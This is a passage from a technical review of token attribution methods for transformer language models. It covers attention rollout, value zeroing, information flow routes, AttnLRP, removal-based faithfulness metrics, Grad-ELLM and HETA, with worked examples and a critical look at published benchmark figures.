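Attention rollout corrects a different problem, which is that attention in the upper layers refers to mixtures and not to individual tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads of each layer, which gives a matrix $W^{(l)}$, and mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to allow for the residual stream:

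$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, which adds up all the paths from an input token to a position in the top layer. In a small six-layer model choosing between singular and plural verbs, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer.

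That model was an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other. In a decoder-only model, rollout is biased towards the start of the text. For example, suppose a text has two tokens, where the first can attend only to itself and the second attends equally to both. Under rollout, the second position keeps 3/4 of its own content in each layer and takes 1/4 from the first. After $L$ layers, the second token's share at its own position is $0.75^L$, or 56% for two layers and 0.01% for 32. With 32 layers, rollout would give the first token practically all the credit for whatever the model writes next, regardless of what the two tokens are. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can see.

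In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested rollout on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They replaced tokens in order of their scores, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. Random scores give an area of about 0. Rollout did worse than chance, with −0.64 on film reviews and −3.49 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, so the bias towards early tokens may not be the only cause of these poor results.

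### Value zeroing

Value zeroing is a removal experiment inside a single layer. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head and recompute the layer's output at position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original one:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(y_i^{\,\text{without } v_j},\ y_i\right)$$

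The query and key of token $j$ do not change, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same. The comparison uses the layer's final output, so it includes the effect of the feed-forward block, which attention-based scores leave out. Mohebbi and colleagues combine the layers' matrices by rollout to get scores for the whole network.

The method leaves the attention weights alone because they shift when a token disappears. Mohebbi's blog post *value zeroing* describes a classifier that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." The model attends mostly to "great", but when a mask replaces that word, its attention moves to "liked" and its confidence in a positive prediction stays the same. A removal test would therefore count a map that highlights "great" as wrong. That is a fair test of whether the prediction depended on "great" alone, but not of where the model got its information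 in the original run.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", in which BERT had to fill in the verb and only the word "pictures" determines whether it is singular or plural. Value zeroing identified the decisive word better than the other layer-wise methods, while raw attention did worse than random scores. Value zeroing correlated only weakly with the effects of blanking out words, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. The figures for DeepLift, a relative of the gradient methods, were 0.20 and 0.29. The study tested only encoders.

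### Information flow routes

IFR scores each term in the decomposition by how close it comes to the total. If $y$ is a sum of vectors and $z$ is one of them, then

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big)$$

Dividing each proximity by the sum of all the proximities gives its share of the total. The measure comes from ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà developed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) to cover the whole attention block, not just the attention weights.

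In the example with tokens A and B, suppose the residual stream contributes (1, −0.4). The result of the attention step is then $y = (3, 1)$, which has an L1 norm of 4.

| Contribution | $z$ | $\lVert y - z\rVert_1$ | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (1, −0.4) | 3.4 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Token A, attention weight 0.8 | (0, 0.4) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Token B, attention weight 0.2 | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 75% |

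Ferrando and Voita apply this measure from the top of the network down. They start with the final vector at the position that predicts the next token, keep every connection whose share exceeds a threshold, and repeat the calculation for the vectors at the lower ends of those connections. The feed-forward block's share stays at the same position. The connections they keep form a graph of routes. To get a token attribution, one passes the shares down through the layers to the input.

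Proximity can miss large contributions that cancel each other out. Suppose that two more heads add (7, 0) and (−7, 0) to the example. The total is still (3, 1), and both new vectors have a proximity of 0, although removing either one would change the total greatly. Proximity also cannot be negative, so IFR never shows a token as counting against an output.

IFR also includes everything that contributed to the representation, even if it is not specific to the task. Ferrando and Voita compared it with activation patching, which copies internal signals from one prompt into another to see which components change the answer. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes IFR found contained most of the attention heads that patching had already identified, along with several that were active for almost any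 prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both techniques, likewise notes that IFR tends to find more generic components and larger circuits. Unlike patching, however, IFR does not need carefully matched pairs of prompts, which are hard to construct for an ordinary mathematics problem.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the value of the target, such as a logit, and distributes it backwards as "relevance". Its original purpose, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts, was to score the pixels that an image classifier relied on. Its central principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total:

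$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x)$$

In a linear step, $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a neuron has inputs 3 and 2 with weights 2 and −1, its value is 6 − 2 = 4. A relevance of 4 at the neuron becomes 6 for the first input and −2 for the second. LRP can therefore show evidence against an output, unlike IFR. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged. In a purely linear network, each input's final score equals the effect of setting that input to zero.

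These rules are inadequate for several operations in transformers. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the unreliability of gradient explanations mainly to attention heads and normalisation. Their version of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants, so in the attention step all relevance flows through the value vectors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations also left out the feed-forward blocks.

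CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so it misses the influence tokens have when their keys direct attention to a particular place. Some tokens matter for this reason even if their value vectors add little. AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, therefore propagates relevance through the attention weights as well.

**Matrix products.** The attention output is a sum of products of a weight and a value. AttnLRP divides the relevance among the products in proportion to their size and then splits each share equally between the two factors. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ receives

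$$R(\alpha_{ij}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \frac{\alpha_{ij}v_{jp}}{O_{ip}}\,R(O_{ip})$$

where $p$ runs over the entries of the head's output $O_i$. The equal split matches the Shapley value of two factors that are both necessary. The same rule divides relevance between queries and keys.

**Softmax.** Let $a_j$ be the match scores that enter the softmax and $\alpha_j$ the attention weights that leave it. A linear approximation at the actual input gives

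$$R(a_j) = a_j\Big(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j\sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big)$$

Match scores of 2 and 1 give softmax weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second 0, the match scores receive relevances of 0.54 and −0.27. These add up to 0.27, and a hidden bias term absorbs the remaining 0.73. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each one, so part of its output does not come from its input. They count the absorbed relevance as conserved, but it never reaches a token, which is why Tan and colleagues describe AttnLRP as relaxing strict conservation.

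**Normalisation layers.** AttnLRP passes relevance through the normalisation step unchanged, as CP-LRP does. This had been a rule of thumb until Achtibat and colleagues derived it. A linear approximation like the previous one would be useless here because the bias term would absorb almost all the relevance.

On Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on Wikipedia in the same test that rollout failed. CP-LRP scored 1.72 and 7.85, integrated gradients 1.23 and 4.05, and input times gradient 0.12 and 0.18. The differences are large, but AttnLRP's developers reported them, and the test replaces tokens with a baseline value, which can produce out-of-distribution inputs.

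AttnLRP has gaps of its own. According to Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the encoding of token positions and violate conservation as a result. A more basic problem is that the scores can depend on the order of the arithmetic. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, consider the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. Halving the relevance at each multiplication gives these scores:

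| Order of multiplication | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both orders compute the same function, so no intervention on the input could justify different maps. You et al. also built two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders. The correlation between the two classifiers' AttnLRP scores was 0.79, when it should have been 1.

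### Cost and access

| Method | Computation for a context of $n$ tokens | Scores differ between candidate output tokens | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 forward pass | No | No |
| Value zeroing | Roughly as much as $n$ forward passes | No | No |
| IFR | 1 forward pass | No | No |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Yes | Yes |

Rollout and IFR need some further arithmetic on the stored results of the forward pass. On a batch of 50 prompts, IFR took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. Value zeroing takes a lot of computation because it recomputes every layer once for each token. AttnLRP needs a lot of memory to store all the intermediate results for its backward pass, but it can reduce this by running the forward pass twice. IFR and AttnLRP normally explain one output token at a time, while FlashTrace, which builds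 on IFR, explains a whole span at once.

Rollout, value zeroing and IFR start from the vector at a position. That vector is the same for every candidate next token, so these methods cannot explain why the model chose one token over another. AttnLRP, by contrast, can start from the difference between the two tokens' logits.

Anyone who uses these methods has to run the model themselves. Rollout needs the attention weights, which commercial interfaces do not return. Value zeroing and IFR also need the internal vectors and the matrices that transform them, and AttnLRP has to propagate relevance through every weight matrix. Newer methods that use internal signals, such as HETA and Grad-ELLM, have the same restriction. The methods also depend on the architecture, since each new type of layer may require its own propagation rule.

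### Contribution and causal effect

A token can contribute a great deal to a representation without affecting the output. In the example above, IFR attributed 75% of the vector (3, 1) to token B. Suppose this vector feeds directly into the logits, and the difference between two candidate tokens' logits is the vector's first entry minus twice its second, which is 3 − 2 = 1. Token A subtracts 0.8 from this difference, and the residual stream adds 1.8. Token B's contribution of (2, 1) adds 2 − 2 = 0, so removing it would leave the difference unchanged.

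Pan and colleagues accept this point when describing FlashTrace. They say proximity measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not its direct causal effect, and they rely on perturbation tests to show that the scores predict causal importance. The objection applies less to AttnLRP because it starts from a logit, but its rules are also approximations, and conservation guarantees only that the scores add up. Researchers therefore have to check all of these scores by intervening, either by removing text or by using the scores to repair a wrong answer, which they have done with some success for AttnLRP.

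How the two versions of LRP compare depends on the intervention used to test them. You et al. compared both on BERT with exact leave-one-out scores, obtained by masking one token at a time. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. Most of AttnLRP's disadvantage came from its softmax rule in the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

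When You et al. instead removed tokens cumulatively and compared the curves for the two orders of removal, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP on the short reviews (0.83 versus 0.79). On the longer IMDB reviews, CP-LRP scored 6.75, AttnLRP 6.36 and leave-one-out only 3.14. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, which probably explains why the effects of removing single words were so poor at predicting the effect of removing many together.

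## Removal tests and the amount of text they remove

Most of the evidence on whether token attributions are faithful comes from removal tests, in which researchers remove input tokens according to their scores and measure how the model's output changes. If an attribution is faithful, the output should change a lot without the highest-scored tokens and very little when only those tokens remain. The simplest tests remove a fixed number of tokens. Published results show ReAGent, Noiser and HETA ahead of other methods on Soft-NC and Soft-NS, but in these metrics the scores also determine how much text is removed. A method can therefore do well either because its attributions are faithful or merely because its scores are high.

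### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a model labels the review "a gorgeous witty film" as "positive" with a probability of 0.90. An attribution map scores "gorgeous" at 0.9, "witty" at 0.5, and "a" and "film" at 0.1 each. The probabilities below are invented.

| Highest-scored words | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| gorgeous | 0.80 | 0.85 |
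| gorgeous, witty | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| gorgeous, witty, a | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| all four | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Let $R_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored tokens of an input $X$. Comprehensiveness is the probability that the output $y$ loses without them, and sufficiency is 1 minus what it loses when only they remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = p(y \mid X) - p(y \mid X \setminus R_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}_k = 1 - \max\big(0,\ p(y \mid X) - p(y \mid R_k)\big)$$

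Higher is better for both. Some papers report only the loss $p(y \mid X) - p(y \mid R_k)$ as sufficiency, in which case lower is better.

For $k = 1$, the map has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.95. For $k = 2$, the values are 0.35 and 1. Comprehensiveness is low at $k = 1$ because the evidence is redundant. "Witty" still marks the review as positive when "gorgeous" is gone. Many studies average the change over several values of $k$ so that the result depends less on any one value. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The results also depend on whether the test deletes words or replaces them.

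### Deletion curves, RISE and MAS

A deletion curve plots the output as tokens are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-scored. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced it in 2018 together with RISE, an attribution method for images, and papers on language models often call the area under the curve RISE. Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, the curve for the film review has the values 1, 0.75, 0.125, 0.05 and 0, and the area under it is 0.36. A lower area is better, because the output falls early when a good map determines the order of removal. If the map had ranked the words in the opposite order, the area would have been 0.84.

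An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds tokens in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. In this example, the curve reaches 0.875 of its full height with "gorgeous" alone, and the area under it is 0.84.

RISE uses only the order of the scores. MAS, short for magnitude aligned scoring, also checks their sizes. Let $r(t)$ be the rescaled output after removal of a share $t$ of the tokens, and $a(t)$ the share of the total attribution that belongs to the tokens still present. In its basic deletion form,

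$$\text{MAS} = \int_0^1 \big(r(t) + |r(t) - a(t)|\big)\,dt$$

The second term penalizes a map when the share of attribution removed differs from the share of output lost. The film map's scores add up to 1.6, so removing "gorgeous" takes away 56% of the attribution but only 25% of the rescaled output. The penalty is 0.08, and MAS is 0.44. A map with the scores 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 in the same order would also have a RISE of 0.36, but its MAS would be 0.57 because its score for "witty" is close to zero.

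### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat every token above the cut-off alike, so a score of 0.9 counts as much as one of 0.5. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed a softer form of removal, where a random mask zeroes parts of each token's vector in proportion to its score. The paper reported that the soft versions identified the more faithful explanations more consistently than the original metrics did. Supporters also expect partly masked inputs to be less out-of-distribution than inputs with whole words missing, although a vector with many zeros does not match any ordinary word either.

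With scores between 0 and 1, the mask for the vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ of token $i$ is

$$\mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

where $q_i = s_i$ in the sufficiency test and $q_i = 1 - s_i$ in the comprehensiveness test. A token with a score of 0.9 thus keeps about 90% of its vector in the first test and 10% in the second. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, describe a variant that makes one random draw per token and keeps or blanks the whole vector.

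The original soft metrics used the probability of a class label. When Zhao and Shan adapted them to text generation, they found that almost any disturbance wiped out nearly all of a specific token's probability, so the probability loss could not distinguish good maps from bad ones. They therefore compare the model's whole output distributions $P$ and $P'$, before and after masking, by their Hellinger distance:

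$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible token in common. Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance between the original output and the output for an input of zeros. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the distances from the original output after the two kinds of masking. Then

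$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher scores are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. In the film example, suppose the only possible outputs are "positive" and "negative" and blanking a word has the same effect as deleting it. The distance between (0.90, 0.10) and the all-zero output (0.50, 0.50) is 0.325. If one draw of the sufficiency mask keeps only "gorgeous", the output is (0.85, 0.15), the distance is 0.054 and Soft-NS is 0.83. If one draw of the comprehensiveness mask removes only "gorgeous", the output is (0.80, 0.20), the distance is 0.100 and Soft-NC is 0.31. Real evaluations average over many draws, and for long outputs Zhao and Shan evaluate every fifth generated token.

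### Why higher scores can win

A map that gives every token a score of 1 does not show which tokens matter, but its Soft-NS is still 1, the highest possible value, because the sufficiency mask keeps the entire text and the output does not change. Its Soft-NC is also 1, because the comprehensiveness mask removes the entire text and the metric then measures the effect of erasing the whole input.

The same thing happens in milder form whenever two methods' scores have different averages. With $m$ tokens, the expected number of tokens that the sufficiency mask keeps is

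$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i = m\bar{s}$$

and the comprehensiveness mask removes the same number. A higher average $\bar{s}$ can therefore help in both tests. The faithfulness score that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used for Noiser is the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so it counts the advantage twice.

Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much text each method's scores kept. Saliency is another name for the plain gradient score.

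| Scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of six real methods. They scored 0.132, while integrated gradients scored 0.089, so this cannot be a ranking by faithfulness. Value zeroing, which kept the fewest words, came last. The amount of text kept or removed does not fully explain the results, because Grad-ELLM had a higher Soft-NC than random scores even though its mask removed fewer words.

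### Matching the retention rate

Huang and Chan's correction gives every method the same expected amount of text. It raises all the scores of a map to a power $\alpha$ and chooses $\alpha$ so that their average equals a set retention rate $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The film map's scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.4. With $\alpha = 2$, they become 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.27, so the mask keeps about 1.1 words instead of 1.6. An $\alpha$ of about 0.66 would raise the average to 0.5. Changing $\alpha$ keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the ratios between their scores. Squaring, for instance, increases the ratio between "gorgeous" and "witty" from 1.8 to 3.2. A score of exactly 0 stays 0 for every positive $\alpha$, so a map with many zeros cannot reach a high retention rate without further adjustment.

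Huang and Chan compute the corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, at 19 retention rates from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks per rate, and report the area under each metric's curve. In π-Soft-NC, the retention rate $\pi$ is the share of text that the mask removes, despite its name.

This correction does not simply favour maps that spread their scores widely. Random scores are the most evenly spread, yet they have the lowest average π-Soft-NS for both models in the main comparison.

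### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan also propose an attribution method of their own, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. It adapts a method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one attention layer, the score of token $i$ is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's value vector and $\lambda_i$ is a weight based on attention. The factor $w_c$ is the gradient of the target logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output at the position that predicts the next token. A token scores highly if the model attends to it and its value vector raises the target logit. Grad-ELLM then adds up the scores from several layers.

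Grad-ELLM's gradient makes its map specific to the target, unlike IFR's proximity shares. In the earlier example, IFR gave token B 75% of the credit even though removing B would not change the logit difference. Grad-ELLM gives B a score of 0. Token A lowers the difference by 0.8, but the maximum sets its negative score to 0, so the map cannot show that A counts against the output.

Grad-ELLM also replaces the softmax in the attention weights with a function that rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. For match scores of 5, 3 and 1, the softmax gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, whereas the rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The rescaled weights are meant to reveal tokens that resemble the attended one and may carry similar information. They also produce denser maps, which helps explain why Grad-ELLM kept 62 words on IMDb.

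On an IMDb review with Llama, the method took 0.32 seconds, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients, 17.5 for ReAGent and 45.2 for value zeroing.

### The corrected comparison

Huang and Chan compared eight methods and random scores on five datasets: IMDb, SST-2, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a paragraph), TellMeWhy (questions about why characters in a short story act as they do) and WikiBio. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows averages over the datasets, with one column that leaves out BoolQ. Higher is better throughout.

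| Scores | Llama π-Soft-NS | Llama π-Soft-NC | Llama π-Soft-NC without BoolQ | Mistral π-Soft-NS | Mistral π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLift | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.549 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.543 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
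| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.476 | 0.419 | 0.502 |

On π-Soft-NS, every method beats random scores, by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama and by 0.05 to 0.10 for Mistral. Apart from ReAGent, the methods score so close together that the test hardly distinguishes them. Grad-ELLM ranks seventh of nine for both models.

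Grad-ELLM has the highest average π-Soft-NC for both models, but its lead over random scores is 0.14 for Llama and only 0.02 for Mistral. For Llama, attention, value zeroing and ReAGent fall below random. For Mistral, input times gradient and saliency fall below random, and integrated gradients ties with it. On SST-2 with Mistral, random scores beat all eight methods.

The Llama average depends heavily on BoolQ, where the areas range from 1.56 to 2.40. Values above 1 mean partial removal changed the output more than full removal, which can happen when the all-zero input produces an output close to the original. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth place, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLift, and only ReAGent remains below random.

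Two choices in the set-up also affect the ranking. Huang and Chan tried Grad-ELLM with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and picked the best number for each dataset and model using the same metrics they report, which probably inflates its results. They ran ReAGent with at most 32 rounds and two repetitions to save time, whereas its developers had needed 108 to 364 rounds on average. ReAGent's poor results may be due more to these limits than to the method itself.

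Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only at high retention rates. On SST-2 with Llama, they did so on π-Soft-NS mainly at rates between 0.5 and 0.65. On π-Soft-NC, some methods beat random scores only at rates of 0.6 and above, when the mask removed more than half the text. People who read heat maps usually care about the few brightest words, and at low rates this test gives little reason to trust those words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the model needs more context to do the task.

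The ranking changes again when the attention weights are held fixed. In a second version of the test, Huang and Chan reused the attention weights from the original run for the masked text, so only the content of the tokens changed. Value zeroing then had the highest π-Soft-NC for Llama, at 0.532, compared with 0.500 for Grad-ELLM and 0.466 for random scores. For Mistral, Grad-ELLM still had the highest, at 0.664, compared with 0.602 for random scores. In the ordinary version of the test on Llama-3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM scored only slightly higher than raw attention (0.420 compared with 0.416), while DeepLift, input times gradient and integrated gradients scored slightly below random.

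Ordinary deletion and insertion curves avoid the retention problem because each step removes or adds the same number of tokens for every method. Huang and Chan drew these curves for the three classification datasets in steps of 5% of the tokens. They counted how often the predicted class flipped, so a larger area under the curve is better for deletion and a smaller one is better for insertion.

| Test | Best method for Llama | Random | Best method for Mistral | Random |
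|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Value zeroing, 0.286 | 0.231 | Attention, 0.302 | 0.238 |
| Insertion | DeepLift, 0.142 | 0.213 | Saliency, 0.140 | 0.224 |

All the methods beat random scores in these tests, except ReAGent in deletion for Mistral. Raw attention did surprisingly well on the sentiment reviews, given how often it highlights irrelevant tokens in other settings. Gradient methods did best on BoolQ. Grad-ELLM was among the better methods for deletion, but on insertion it beat only ReAGent and random scores. The Grad-ELLM paper attributes this to the method's dense maps, in which small amounts of noise can change how the words rank.

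### How HETA works

The largest published lead on Soft-NC belongs to HETA. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities for each token $i$ and target token $T$:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The transition influence $M_i$ is based on attention rollout. It follows the attention paths that end at the target position and weights each one by the length of the token's transformed value vector. The values of $M_i$ sum to 1. They act as a gate, since a token with an $M_i$ near 0 gets a score near 0 regardless of the other terms. Rollout in a deep decoder favours the first tokens of a text, and $M_i$ may have the same bias.

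**Curvature.** $S_i$ measures the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, which show how quickly the gradient changes. These derivatives are part of a matrix called the Hessian. The full matrix is too large to compute, so HETA estimates the sizes of its entries by multiplying it with random vectors.

Information loss, $I_i$, measures how much the model's output distribution changes when token $i$ is masked. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distribution with the token present and the one with it masked. This is a form of leave-one-out that uses the whole output distribution.

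By default, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. Pramanik and colleagues justify the curvature term by pointing to inputs where the gradient vanishes, but the term doesn't help in their main example, the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point (0, 0). The gradient and the second derivatives are all 0 there, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would increase the output. For a smooth version of the function, $\log(1 + e^z)$ at $z = -5$, the slope and the second derivative are almost equally small, at 0.0067 and 0.0066. Curvature does help at a smooth peak, such as $-x^2$ at $x = 0$, where the slope is 0 and the second derivative is −2.

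The estimate of $S_i$ also uses only the part of the Hessian for token $i$, so it ignores interactions between tokens, although the theoretical definition of $S_i$ includes them. If the model needs two tokens and their joint effect is the product $ab$, the second derivatives with respect to $a$ alone and $b$ alone are both 0, so only HETA's masking term can give either token a positive score.

### HETA's lead on Soft-NC

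Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA has a Soft-NC of 10.3 on LongRA with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The best of nine rivals, PML, which matches the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the context, scores 2.05. HETA leads by 9.2 to 1.89 on TellMeWhy and by 3.80 to 1.91 on WikiBio. Its results are similar on Phi-3, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B, and it also leads on Soft-NS.

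These figures are almost certainly log-ratios to random scores, on which a negative value means worse than random. They cannot be raw Soft-NC and Soft-NS, because neither metric can be negative and Soft-NS cannot exceed 1, but the results include a Soft-NC of −1.48 for attention rollout and a Soft-NS of 2.31 for HETA. Zhao and Shan, whose version of the metrics Pramanik and colleagues adopted, report the same log-ratio as Noiser's developers, and many of the rivals' figures in HETA's table match ones that Zhao and Shan had published two years earlier. The table below compares the Soft-NC results for LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, in that order.

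| Rival in HETA's GPT-J results | Soft-NC reported by Pramanik and colleagues | Soft-NC in Zhao and Shan, averaged over six models | Method to which Zhao and Shan's figures belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 1.42, 1.46, 0.49 | 1.423, 1.463, 0.490 | Input times gradient |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87, 1.54, 1.38 | 1.865, 1.536, 1.384 | Integrated gradients |
| TDD-backward | 1.10, 1.89, 0.11 | 1.101, 1.892, 0.108 | Gradient SHAP |
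| Attention rollout | 0.41, 0.25, 1.91 | 0.412, 0.249, 1.906 | LIME |
| fAML | 0.21, 0.05, 0.21 | 0.209, 0.047, 0.211 | Attention rollout |

The Soft-NS figures for these five rows also match, making 30 matching numbers in all, too many to match by chance. Someone probably copied the older averages and attached the wrong labels, so four of the five rows show a different method from the one named, and none of the five is specific to GPT-J. Several figures for Llama-3.1-70B also match Zhao and Shan's results for OPT-6.7B, a much smaller and older model. Four competing methods each have the same results on Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) as on Qwen2.5 (3 billion), to the second decimal, on all three datasets and both metrics.

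Pramanik and colleagues report a Soft-NC of 1.68 for ReAGent on LongRA with GPT-J, but ReAGent's developers, Zhao and Shan, had measured 5.48 for the same model and task. With that score for ReAGent, HETA would still lead, but by much less than it leads PML, which scored 2.05.

HETA's own value of 10.3 is also hard to believe if it is on the same scale. With natural logarithms, HETA's Soft-NC would be about 30,000 times that of random scores. Since a Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, removing text according to random scores would typically have changed the output by at most about 0.00003. That is hard to reconcile with removing any appreciable part of prompts that average 36 tokens.

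The uncorrected metrics are also unstable. When Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent's settings on a small GPT-2 model, averaging five runs instead of three raised its Soft-NC score on LongRA from 1.48 to 4.01. These scores are logarithms, so the underlying value grew by a factor of more than 12.

If HETA's scores are higher on average than its rivals', its comprehensiveness mask removes more text and its sufficiency mask keeps more. HETA's published examples highlight several words with scores of at least 0.5 for a single target, so on that scale the scores of one map do not sum to 1. Scores from a method such as ReAGent do sum to 1, so a mask based on them would remove about one token's worth of text from a 36-token prompt. It is therefore unclear whether HETA finds better tokens or just disturbs more of the prompt. Running all the methods at the same retention rate would answer this question.

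One of HETA's experiments shows why the scale of the scores matters. Pramanik and colleagues removed the gate $M_i$ in one variant and gave every token the same gate value in another, so the two variants' maps differ only by a constant factor. Yet their Soft-NC values were 4.31 and 3.89, a difference of about twice the reported upper limit on the variation between runs. The full method scored 9.78, and each of the three components alone scored between 2.23 and 3.12. The components may well complement each other, but on an uncorrected metric part of the gain could again come from larger scores. The 9.78 is also described as an average over datasets for GPT-J, but the main results for that model average 7.8.

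### Distractor paragraphs and decoding settings

HETA's distractor test leaves all the text in place, so it avoids the retention problem. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 inputs by joining a passage from a story summary, a passage from a science quiz and the quiz question. In their example, a sentence about a character returning to her village after a winter storm is followed by one stating that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves. The question asks where in the plant photosynthesis takes place. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked the tokens needed to answer, and the researchers used the tokens that both marked.

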